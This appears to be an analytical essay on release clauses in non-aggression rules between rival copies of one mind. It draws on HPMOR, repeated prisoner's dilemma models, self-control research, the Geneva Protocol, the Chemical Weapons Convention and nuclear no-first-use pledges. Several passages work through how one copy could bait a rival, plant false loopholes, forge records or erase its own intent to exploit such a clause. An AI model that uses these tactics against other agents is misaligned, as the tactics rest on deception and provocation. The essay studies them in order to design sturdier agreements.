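By the end of chapter 111, Voldemort has given Harry back his wand and the pouch that holds his equipment. Voldemort then pretends to have become mortal, gasping that his "great creation", the network of magical objects that keeps his mind alive when his body dies, "is gone, it is severed". Harry shoots at him. Voldemort blocks the shots with earth, stops pretending, and tells Harry that the curse has lifted.

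When Harry attacked, he triggered the release clause and freed Voldemort from two restraints, the curse and his own conditional promise not to raise his hand against Harry. By Voldemort's account, the curse had taken hold of him but not of the infant Harry, so Harry had been free to attack all along.

The pretence was necessary because of the curse's wording. Only an attempt on a copy's immortality counts, so Harry had to believe that he was killing Voldemort for good. He was wrong, because the network was intact, but the attempt was enough, and Voldemort tells him "you tried to end my true life".

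A trigger that required real danger to the victim would have prevented this trick. But it would also penalise good defences, because a copy with a strong shield would stay bound while its rival kept attacking until one attack got through.

A reader in Gondolinian's thread on chapter 112 pointed out that Voldemort also appeared to be casting a killing curse at Harry's friend Hermione, which gave Harry a separate reason to shoot. Hermione isn't a copy, so threatening her didn't count as an attack under the curse binding the copies, but Harry's response did. A provoker can therefore threaten something the rule doesn't protect and wait for a response that the rule forbids. Whoever writes the rule could count threats to bystanders as attacks, but this would create many more ways to trigger the release clause.

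### Baba Yaga's truce

Voldemort tells Harry the other story in chapter 108. Baba Yaga, a feared witch, agreed to teach at the school of magic under a truce. Nobody trusted her, so she and everyone at the school signed an oath that a magical object, the Goblet of Fire, would enforce. She swore not to shed a drop of their blood or take anything of theirs, and they swore the same in return.

One of the signatories, Perenelle, wanted Baba Yaga's Philosopher's Stone, which can keep its owner alive indefinitely. Perenelle gained Baba Yaga's trust, then arranged for her to shed a little of Perenelle's blood without meaning harm. The Goblet treated this as a breach and left Baba Yaga defenceless. Perenelle killed her and took the Stone, apparently without penalty for breaking her own side of the oath.

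Baba Yaga set off this trigger, and Perenelle benefited. The trigger was flawed because it depended on a drop of blood, regardless of what anyone intended. An oath against deliberate harm would have protected Baba Yaga.

In Gondolinian's thread on chapter 108, a reader found it odd that Voldemort had so little admiration for Perenelle, who had outwitted a much more powerful witch. His curse nonetheless avoids the mistake in the oath, because an accidental scratch is not an attempt on anyone's life and so would not release the copies from it. But one copy could still provoke another into attacking, because the release depends on what the attacker was trying to do and not on what the other copy did to cause the attack.

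### When baiting pays

A simple illustrative model shows when provocation is worthwhile, using G = 10 and L = 20 from the search model.

Copy A pretends to be weak, and copy B takes the bait. B's attack succeeds with probability s, in which case A loses L. If the attack fails, A is free to strike back while B is exposed, and A gains G. Baiting is therefore worth:

(1 − s)G − sL = 10 − 30s

This is positive when s is below G/(G + L), or 1/3. If A's defences reduce s to 0.1, a successful bait is worth 7. Even if setting the trap lowers A's payoff by 1, it is worth setting as long as B takes the bait more than one time in seven.

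A clause that releases only the copy that was attacked therefore still rewards any copy that can safely provoke an attack. The clause is meant to help copies that are vulnerable to attack, but those that aren't vulnerable have the most reason to provoke one.

Limiting what a released copy may do makes baiting less attractive. If a proportionate response gained A only 4, baiting would be worthwhile only when s was below 4/24, or 1/6. If A could do no more than stop the attack, it would gain nothing by inviting one. But the limit also weakens the deterrent to genuine attackers.

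A can also plant a false loophole for B to find. Suppose a copy that uses a real loophole gains 10, because its victim cannot respond, and a copy that falls into a trap loses 20. Using an apparent loophole is then worthwhile only if the chance of a trap is below one third. So false loopholes could discourage attacks, even if the copies planting them only want an excuse to attack.

### Greedy targets and frightened ones

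Readers disagreed about whether Harry should have taken the shot. One reader in Gondolinian's thread argued that if you pass up an opening because it might be a trap, you will probably pass up every opening. Another replied that the opening might be a trick to free Voldemort from his promise, so it was probably unwise to take the first one.

The right answer depends on what happens if the target does nothing. Take the search model with a release clause and a response probability of r = 0.5. Attacking through a real opening is worth 10 − 18r, which is 1. Let x be the chance that the opening is a trap, and suppose that walking into a trap costs 20. Attacking is then worth:

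(1 − x) − 20x = 1 − 21x

Attacking has an expected payoff of 1 − 21x. A copy that could otherwise live in peace gets 0 by holding back, so it should attack only if x is below 1/21, or about 5%. A copy that is certain its rival will otherwise attack expects to lose 14 by holding back, so it should attack if x is below 5/7, or about 71%.

A frightened copy can therefore reasonably take bait that a greedy one would refuse, and a provoker does best to combine an opening with a threat. Voldemort did this to Harry, who had good reason to think he would never get another chance.

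A knows what would tempt B because the same thing would tempt A. But B can also reason from their likeness, by estimating how often it would make such a careless mistake itself and how often it would fake one. If B thinks it would leave a real opening 1% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, it should expect an opening left by its copy to be a trap five times out of six, so even the frightened copy should hold back.

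### False alarms

The clause can also release the copies when nobody has attacked or meant to provoke an attack. Suppose that each of two copies independently has a 1% chance of wrongly registering an attack in each period. The chance that at least one does so in a given period is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. If release is permanent, the first false alarm ends the peace, on average after about 50 periods. The peace has about a 13% chance of lasting 100 periods.

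Collective release makes this worse. If twenty copies each have an independent 1% chance of a false alarm per period, and any alarm frees all of them from their commitment towards the supposed attacker, the chance of an alarm in a given period is about 18%, and the average wait is between five and six periods. Copies whose detectors all fail at the same moment have fewer separate alarms, but they cannot correct one another.

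One remedy is to require two independent detectors to agree before a copy is released. If each detector gives a false alarm in 1% of periods, both do so in the same period only once in 10,000, and the average wait until either of two copies is falsely released rises to about 5,000 periods. However, the copies also miss more real attacks. If each detector catches 90% of attacks, only 81% are caught by both, and an attacker who can blind either detector prevents the release altogether.

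A shorter release also limits the damage. If each false alarm leads to two periods of fighting before peace resumes, two copies that each have a 1% error rate spend about 4% of their time fighting.

### Generosity and contrition

Game theorists have studied similar mistakes in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

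Suppose two copies are playing tit-for-tat and A attacks once by mistake. B attacks in the next round, when A is peaceful again. A then attacks in reply, and they keep taking turns. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each now averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. Further mistakes can restore peace or lead both copies to attack every round. If mistakes keep happening, however rarely, the copies spend equal time in all four cells of the payoff table in the long run, so the average falls to 2.25.

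In generous tit-for-tat, a player overlooks each attack with probability g and otherwise retaliates. A player that attacks once and then returns to peace gains 2 in the first round, but with probability 1 − g it faces retaliation in the next round and gets 0 instead of 3. The attack doesn't pay off if 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so players can overlook up to one attack in three without making attacks profitable. At that level, a mistaken attack leads to two retaliations on average before peace returns.

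In contrite tit-for-tat, a player that attacks by mistake accepts the retaliation without attacking back. After A's mistake, B attacks once while A keeps the peace, and then both return to peace. A gets 5 and then 0, while B gets 0 and then 5. A player can't profit by attacking on purpose and pretending to be sorry, because it would get 5 over the two rounds instead of the 6 it would get from peace.

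Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested both remedies. They took the 63 strategies from one of Axelrod's earlier computer tournaments and added random errors in carrying out moves. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against strategies not designed for noise. Once the other players had adapted to the noise, contrite tit-for-tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation. Wu and Axelrod also tried Pavlov, a strategy that changes its move whenever its last payoff was low, and found that its success depended too much on its opponents.

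A release clause can be generous, letting the victim overlook some attacks. With r = 0.5, a victim that overlooks one attack in three still responds to a third of all attacks. In the search model, this is just enough to deter searching for a loophole, whatever the other copy does. Overlooking one apparent attack in three also lengthens the average wait before a false release from about 50 periods to about 75.

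The word "first" in "unless the other attacks first" already provides for contrition. When A attacks by mistake and B responds, B's response is not a first attack, so A is still bound. Under the shorter clause "unless the other attacks", B's response would release A.

Contrition works only if the copy that made the mistake knows about it. In Wu and Axelrod's tournament, the errors are in players' actions, and a player can see that it attacked when it meant to keep the peace. A false alarm is a mistaken belief. If A wrongly registers an attack and responds, A thinks its response is justified, while B sees an unprovoked attack. Each then waits for the other to show contrition. Generosity still helps here, because it doesn't require either copy to know who was at fault.

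### Who began?

After a false alarm and two or three rounds of retaliation, each copy can point to real attacks by the other and claim to be the victim without lying. A shared record of events could help, but the copies would have to trust whoever kept it, and each knows how it would forge the record itself. Several other methods could settle who attacked first, but each gives a dishonest copy something new to exploit.

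**An intent test** releases the victim only if the attacker meant to cause harm. It would have saved Baba Yaga, but not Harry, who meant to shoot. An attacker can get around it by making an attack look like an accident. With r = 0.5, if attackers can pass off half their attacks as accidents, victims respond to only a quarter of all attacks. In the search model, this is too few to discourage a search for a loophole. A copy that can edit its own memory can also set an attack in motion and then erase the intention.

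**A neutral judge** could look at the evidence and decide who attacked first, but the victim may not have time to wait for a decision. If a victim loses a tenth of its remaining chance to respond each hour it waits, r falls from 0.5 to below 0.28 in less than six hours, and the clause no longer deters a search. The judge could let the victim respond at once and review the case afterwards, with a penalty for any copy that responded without cause. But if an aggressor wins quickly enough, there may be nobody left to enforce the penalty. A judge is also an obvious target for bribery or attack, and if the judge is another copy, it has a stake in the outcome.

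**Denying release to a copy that engineered the breach** deals with provocation directly. Self-defence law has a similar rule. Under the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1962), which influenced many US states' laws, people lose the right to use deadly force in self-defence if they provoked the attack, in the same encounter, in order to kill or seriously injure the attacker. Voldemort and Perenelle would both have lost that right.

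However, real attackers would claim that their victims had baited them, and this would often be hard to disprove because a weak copy looks much like one pretending to be weak. A copy that was merely careless about its security might therefore lose its protection when attacked. If an attacker could plant evidence of a trap beforehand, attacking would be safer with the exception than under the simple clause.

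In a group, the clause's author can reduce the incentive to bait another copy into attacking without having to determine who started the conflict. The clause could allow a copy under attack to defend itself, but leave any punishment to the other copies and forbid the victim to profit from it. A provoker would then risk being attacked and gain nothing, while a real attacker would still face punishment from the rest of the group. But if a bystander, C, stands to gain from punishing A, C can forge evidence that A has attacked B. The copies that punish an attacker would therefore have to gain nothing either, and they might then not bother to act.

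### Exceptions to one's own rules

People who make rules for themselves face a version of this problem in which the same person needs the release, argues for it and decides whether to grant it.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *Breakdown of Will* (2001), describes willpower as a bargain between a person's present and later selves, who are in something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each self would like to give in to temptation while the later ones hold out. It resists because it treats its own choice as a precedent, so giving in today would leave it little reason to expect the later selves to resist.

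Strotz's problem with changing preferences shows how this works. A hyperbolic discounter, who divides the value of a reward t weeks away by 1 + t, takes $100 now over $150 in a week. Suppose the same choice comes up every week, and the person expects to repeat whatever they choose today. Today's choice then settles the next seven as well. Eight weekly payments of $100, starting today, are worth about $272. Eight payments of $150, each a week later, are worth about $274. The person now prefers to wait, even though the $100 is still available.

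Allowing exceptions undermines this arrangement. If the person decides that today is special, perhaps because it is their birthday, they can take the $100 now and still expect to wait on the next seven occasions. That plan is worth about 299, more than keeping the rule is worth. But next week's self can make the same calculation and will find its own special occasion. Once the person notices this, they no longer expect to wait in future, so waiting today no longer preserves any later gains.

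In *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004), Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole give a related account that depends on memory. In their model, people are unsure how much willpower they have and judge it partly from their past actions, which they remember better than their motives. Even a justified exception can therefore do damage. A person who breaks a diet for a good reason may later remember only that they broke it, conclude that they have little willpower, and stop trying. Bénabou and Tirole also use the model to explain why some people keep rules that are much too strict, such as misers who can't bring themselves to spend money. These people fear that a single lapse would lead them to conclude that they have little willpower.

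Both accounts help explain why a bright line, a limit that leaves no room for argument, can work better than a rule with sensible exceptions. "I don't drink" is easier to apply than "I don't drink unless there is something worth celebrating". If someone has a good reason to drink on one day in twenty and talks themselves into a bad one on one day in ten, two thirds of their exceptions rest on bad reasons, and each makes the next easier to justify.

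This favours a clear trigger for the copies, but the case for an unconditional rule is weaker for them than for the drinker. An abstainer loses very little by refusing a harmless drink, and nobody is waiting to exploit the refusal, as a rival with a loophole would exploit a copy's restraint. The copies also have some outside check on their exceptions, because other copies may be able to observe a first attack, whereas only the drinker decides what is worth celebrating.

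### Comparing the two rules

The risk of a baited or mistaken release has to be weighed against the search for loopholes that the clause can prevent. In the search model, under the unconditional rule, both copies search, and each gets −2.92 on average. With a release clause and r = 0.5, neither searches, and each gets 0 if nothing goes wrong.

Let u be the chance that somebody baits the other copy or registers an attack by mistake, over the whole time that the model covers, and suppose that the resulting fight costs each copy 8. The clause is then worth −8u to each of them, and it is better than the unconditional rule if:

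8u < 2.92

So the clause is better as long as u is below about 0.37. That leaves a large margin, but the risk of a false alarm accumulates over time. If release is permanent and each copy has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each period, u passes 0.37 in the twenty-third period. With two independent detectors per copy, it takes more than 2,000 periods. Making release temporary or limited would also help by reducing the harm from each mistake. If each copy lost 4 instead of 8 from a mistaken release, the clause would be better for any u below 0.73.

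The limit also depends on how bad the unconditional rule is. Nobody would search under that rule if better enforcement made searching a bad bet, or if the copies were evidential decision theorists who knew they would choose alike. The release clause would then have no search to prevent, so even a small chance of a baited or mistaken release could make it the worse rule.

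## Release clauses in agreements between states

States are rivals rather than copies of one another, but they have tried banning the same weapons both with and without a release clause. The Geneva Protocol, in force since 1928, banned the use of poison gas, but in practice the ban had a release clause. The ban in the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has no such clause.

### The Geneva Protocol and its reservations

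In June 1925 a conference in Geneva on the arms trade produced a one-page agreement not to use poison gas or "bacteriological methods of warfare". It is still in force and had 146 parties in April 2025 (Zanders, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2025). It bans only the use of these weapons, so states could still make and store them, and no one was assigned to check on those states.

The parties to the 1925 Geneva Protocol "agree to be bound as between themselves". Zanders reads this as contractual language, which stops applying if one party breaks the agreement. A state that suffered a gas attack could therefore respond with gas. The Protocol also left states free to use gas against anyone who wasn't a party, including colonies and insurgents.

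Many governments made the point explicit in reservations, which are statements limiting what a state accepts when it joins a treaty. France did so in 1926, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction. Hansard (1955), the record of the British Parliament, gives the text of Britain's 1930 reservation. The king would "cease to be bound by the Protocol towards any Power at enmity with Him" if that power's forces, or its allies' forces, ignored the ban. NTI concludes that such reservations and the Protocol's contractual character made it a no-first-use agreement.

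The British reservation settles most of the choices involved in designing a release clause. The trigger is use, so an enemy could stockpile gas without releasing Britain. Britain is released only towards the offender and the offender's allies, and stays bound towards everyone else. A gas attack on anyone by a power at war with Britain would be enough. The release has no time limit and covers the whole Protocol, so Britain would be free to answer an enemy's use of gas with germ weapons. The Netherlands and the United States wrote narrower reservations that release them only from the ban on gas.

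Israel's reservation, printed in the UN Treaty Series (1971), has a wider trigger that also covers "regular or irregular forces or groups or individuals operating from" an enemy state's territory. This stops an enemy state from attacking through a militia and denying responsibility. But an attack by one person with a canister could also release Israel from its obligation to a neighbour whose government knew nothing about it.

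The delegates in 1925 also worried that a victim of a gas attack might have no means of retaliating. The United States had originally proposed restricting the trade in poison gas, but states without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them helpless against a rival that had one. General de Marinis of Italy argued that restricting trade without banning use would give the gas-producing powers a disproportionate advantage. The Protocol bans use but does not restrict trade, which at least allowed weaker states to buy the means of retaliation.

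### Why armies left gas unused in Europe

After the gas attacks of the First World War, many people expected more in the Second. Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union were all parties to the Geneva Protocol by 1930. All three had gas, but none used it on any scale against the others' armies or cities.

The usual explanation for the restraint, given in The National Interest's *Chemical Weapons*, is deterrence, since each side expected the other to reply in kind. In May 1942 Churchill publicly warned that Britain would use gas against German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union, as The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)* recounts. Britain's reservation released it from the Protocol if an enemy used gas, even against another country, so Churchill could make the threat without announcing an intention to break the Protocol.

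Germany may also have held back for other reasons. Its early victories came quickly and without gas, many of its newer agents weren't ready when the war began, and it later ran short of raw materials. Gas also hinders a fast advance, because the attacker's infantry must soon cross the same ground. *The Nazis developed sarin gas but Hitler was afraid to use it*, an article on the History Channel's website, finds little or no solid evidence for the popular story that Hitler was reluctant because he had been gassed in 1918. Moral scruples are an even less likely explanation. University of Texas at Austin's *The Military Conflict*, which calls historians' answers speculative, notes that the Nazis murdered more than a million people at Auschwitz with hydrogen cyanide.

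I think fear of retaliation explains why Germany didn't use gas better for the end of the war than for the beginning. In 1940 Germany was winning and hardly needed gas. By the summer of 1944 it had every reason to want a new advantage, but its bomber force had almost disappeared, while Allied bombers could reach German cities.

Comparing Europe with other wars of the period helps separate the effect of the Protocol from the effect of being able to retaliate. Italy ratified the Protocol in 1928. Ethiopia joined on 18 September 1935, about two weeks before Italy invaded, and Italy then used mustard gas against it. Italy's breach freed Ethiopia to reply with gas, but Ethiopia had none. Italy defended its conduct as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities that didn't involve gas, but the Protocol doesn't release a state on that ground.

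Japan had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, so it had no obligation to China under the agreement when it used gas and biological weapons there. *World War II air campaign*, a page on an amateur history site, notes that in both Ethiopia and China the attacker faced an opponent with neither chemical weapons nor protective equipment. The United States hadn't ratified the Protocol either. In 1942 President Roosevelt threatened to retaliate in kind if Japan kept using gas against China or other Allied countries, and the United States and Japan never fought a gas war.

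| | Did the Protocol bind the two sides to each other? | Could both sides use gas? | Did either use it on a large scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany and Britain** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Italy and Ethiopia** | Yes | No, only Italy | Yes, Italy |
| **Japan and China** | No | No, only Japan | Yes, Japan |
| **Japan and the United States** | No | Yes | No |

In these four cases, states used gas only against opponents that could not respond, whatever the legal position. This fits the claim that a release clause deters nobody when the probability of a response is zero. It also suggests that the clause may have had little effect, since Japan and the United States had no ban between them and the prospect of retaliation still seems to have been enough to deter the use of gas.

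Four cases are too few to settle the matter, and Germany's other campaigns fit the pattern less well. Germany overran several smaller countries that had little or no gas, and didn't use gas on them. Allies who could retaliate may have protected them, or Germany may simply have been winning without gas.

The means of retaliation were also dangerous to keep. In December 1943 German bombers hit ships in the Italian port of Bari, including the American *John Harvey*, which was secretly carrying mustard gas in case the Allies needed to retaliate. The gas killed dozens of people. Doctors who didn't know about the cargo could easily have suspected a German gas attack, which would have given the Allies a reason to start the exchange of gas attacks that the stockpile was meant to deter.

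### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Convention dates from 1993 and has 193 parties. According to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a summary by the Indian authority that implements the Convention, each state undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Article XXII rules out reservations to the Convention's articles, so no party can add a release clause like those Britain and France attached to the Protocol. Zanders explains that each state makes this commitment separately and remains bound by it even if another state breaks the Convention. Most parties to the Protocol have since withdrawn their reservations to avoid contradicting the Convention.

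The drafters relied on other ways to discourage an attack:

- **Destruction.** Each state must destroy its chemical weapons and the factories that made them. A government that wants to attack then has to rebuild its arsenal, which takes time and may attract attention.
- **Inspection.** States declare their weapons and sites to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors. Any party can also request a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, according to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*.
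- **Assistance.** A state that suffers a chemical attack, or the threat of one, can ask for help, and each party must tell the OPCW what kind of help it could give. Gas masks and antidotes reduce both the victim's losses and the attacker's gains.

Destruction and inspection make loopholes harder to find and mean that looking for them takes more effort. This approach has had considerable success. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, and the unconditional rule did not set off a general race to find a way around it.

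That record is evidence against a sweeping version of the argument for release clauses. But the Convention restrains a victim much less than the copies' unconditional rule, which forbids a victim to attack at all. A state that suffers a gas attack may not reply with gas, and cannot if it has destroyed all its chemical weapons, but it can still reply with bombers, tanks and missiles under the ordinary law of self-defence.

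Article XVI of the Convention also allows a state to withdraw on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the Convention's subject have endangered its supreme interests. A chemical attack would presumably qualify, but a victim that needs to respond at once can't wait three months.

### Syria

Syria joined the Convention on 14 September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. It was already a party to the Geneva Protocol, but NTI notes that the Protocol implicitly leaves out civil wars. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, which left the country in 2014 for destruction, but that the government had not declared everything. It adds that the OPCW later established that government forces had used sarin and chlorine.

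The Convention's inspectors could most easily check the sites Syria chose to declare. The Assad government declared 26 locations, but the OPCW has reason to believe there were about 100 more, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Any state can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but none did in the Convention's first 25 years.

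The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, eight years after it joined, a penalty they had never imposed before. The penalty was small compared with what the government stood to gain in a war for its survival. The stronger responses came from outside the Convention. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase in 2017 after a sarin attack, and in 2018 it bombed chemical weapons sites with Britain and France. Neither operation ended the war or toppled the government.

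The hidden weapons began to be found only after President Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024. In May 2026 OPCW experts found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, although Defence24 reports that 19 of the 26 outstanding questions about its original declaration were still open. In August OPCW experts verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014.

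The Syrian case therefore shows that a government can keep a loophole open for years under an inspected ban, but it is weaker evidence for adding a release clause. The people of Eastern Ghouta had no chemical weapons, so permission to respond in kind would have been useless to them. Such permission would only have allowed a foreign power to gas Syrian soldiers and anyone living nearby.

### Article 60 of the Vienna Convention

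Treaties often have no provision for what happens if a party breaks them. Article 60 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* provides a general release clause for such cases. It applies only to a material breach, so a late report would not normally count. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without justification or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose.

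Who is released depends on the type of treaty and how the breach affects the other parties:

- If the treaty has only two parties, the victim can invoke the breach to suspend or end all or part of it.
- If it has more than two, a party that the breach specially affects can suspend it towards the offender.
- All the other parties, if they agree unanimously, can suspend or end the treaty, either towards the offender alone or for everyone.
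- If one party's breach radically changes the position of every party, any of them except the offender can suspend its own obligations altogether.

The last case fits some disarmament treaties, because a state that discovers another's secret arsenal may no longer be safe if it stays disarmed. But rearming also alarms neighbours that have complied. The same problem arises for copies if one attack frees every copy to attack every other.

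Article 60 releases states more slowly than the reservations to the Geneva Protocol do. A breach only gives other states a ground they can invoke, whereas under Israel's reservation the Protocol lapses "ipso facto" (automatically). A state that invokes Article 60 must notify the other parties and give them at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. During that time the parties can dispute who broke the treaty first, and a quick attack may be over before the procedure is. But a treaty's own provisions about breaches take precedence over Article 60, so states that want a faster release can include one in the treaty.

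Article 60 makes an exception for provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people, especially bans on reprisals against them. If one state started torturing prisoners of war and its enemy could then suspend its own duty not to torture, the enemy's victims would be captured soldiers who hadn't broken the treaty and couldn't make their government obey it.

Retaliation with gas raises the same concern. In 1920 the League of Nations' military advisers judged gas no more cruel than some other weapons when armies used it on each other, but "barbarous and inexcusable" against civilians. Zanders recounts that the head of the commission soon conceded that nobody could confine gas to a chosen area. In 1942 Churchill openly threatened to retaliate against cities. A release clause between two copies is easier to justify, as long as only the copy that attacked suffers the response. If the copies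 share their surroundings with others and a weapon would spread beyond its target, that is a reason to keep the ban on that weapon unconditional and let victims respond by other means.

### No first use of nuclear weapons

A no-first-use pledge is a promise not to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy has used them first. It has the same form as the copies' ban with its release clause, but it is only a declaration of intent.

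China has had a no-first-use pledge since its first nuclear test in 1964. The official wording rules out first use at any time and under any circumstances, so it makes no exception for an enemy that is winning with conventional weapons. Zee News' *How many nuclear weapons China has compared to US and Russia* reports that China still stands by the policy and in 2024 called on other nuclear powers to adopt it.

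India adopted its no-first-use pledge after its 1998 nuclear tests and set out the terms in a government statement in January 2003. It would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere, but it kept the option of nuclear retaliation for a major attack with biological or chemical weapons. In October 2026 India repeated an offer to put its commitment into a multilateral legal agreement, along with a promise not to use nuclear weapons against states that don't have them, according to The Indian Awaaz's *India Reiterates Offer to Make Its Nuclear No-First-Use Commitment Part of a* (2026).

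India's exception is an odd by-product of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which India gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. The exception lets it threaten a nuclear response instead. This may deter a chemical attack, but it also means that an attack with a lesser weapon could lead to the use of a far worse one. The word "major" is also open to interpretation. An enemy might think a small gas attack falls below the threshold, while the Indian government might disagree.

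Either pledge might not hold if the state that made it were losing a war, because no outside body enforces it and a missile built to retaliate can usually strike first as well. India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said in 2019 that the future of India's pledge depended on circumstances. The best outside evidence that a pledge is sincere is a force that could not easily carry out a surprise attack, for example because its warheads are stored away from its missiles.

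By that standard, both pledges now look weaker. Telegraph India's *India deployed 12 nuclear warheads in a year in unparalleled peacetime move* gives the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates for January 2026. India had about 190 warheads and had deployed 12 of them, its first known deployment in peacetime. China had about 620, with 34 deployed. Deployed warheads can be used more quickly, whether in a first strike or in retaliation, so deployment adds to the security dilemma.

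China may be changing when the release takes effect. According to Business Standard's *What China's nuclear turn means for India*, an opinion article, China is moving towards "early-warning counterstrike", in which it would launch its missiles when sensors detected an incoming attack, before any enemy warhead had landed. Launching early protects the missiles from being destroyed on the ground, so it raises the probability of a response. But the trigger would be a sensor reading instead of an explosion, and the government would have minutes to decide whether the reading was correct. If it launched after a false alarm, China would be carrying out a nuclear first strike while believing it was keeping its no-first-use pledge.

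China's no-first-use pledge would forbid a nuclear response to a conventional attack on its missile silos, even as China lost the means to make one. A rival that suspects China would respond with nuclear weapons anyway has reason to discount the pledge. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) finds that widening gaps in perception increasingly shape the nuclear relationship between China and the United States, more than deliberate design does. If so, the pledge may reassure the Chinese officials who wrote it more than it reassures rival states.

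No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, whether or not it had pledged never to use one first. The peace between China and India is therefore weak evidence that their no-first-use pledges work, since fear of retaliation alone could explain it.

### What changes when the rivals are copies

These cases test whether an attacker takes account of the victim's ability to respond, which matters for both states and copies. They don't test arguments in which a copy treats its own choice as evidence of the other's. States differ in their institutions, weapons and information, so a government can't learn what a rival will do by asking what it would do itself.

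In the Second World War, Germany had nerve agents discovered by its own chemists, including sarin, that were far deadlier than anything the Allies had. As The National Interest points out, the Germans didn't know that they were ahead. Their mistake probably helped to keep gas out of the fighting. Germany was much like a copy that has found a loophole alone but suspects that its rivals have found it too, although a copy would have more reason to suspect this.

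Italy and Japan used gas on opponents that were much weaker in chemical weapons. Copies made at the same moment with the same resources would not start out so unequal. A release clause between them would therefore, at first, be more likely than the Protocol was in 1935 to protect a victim that had some means of responding.
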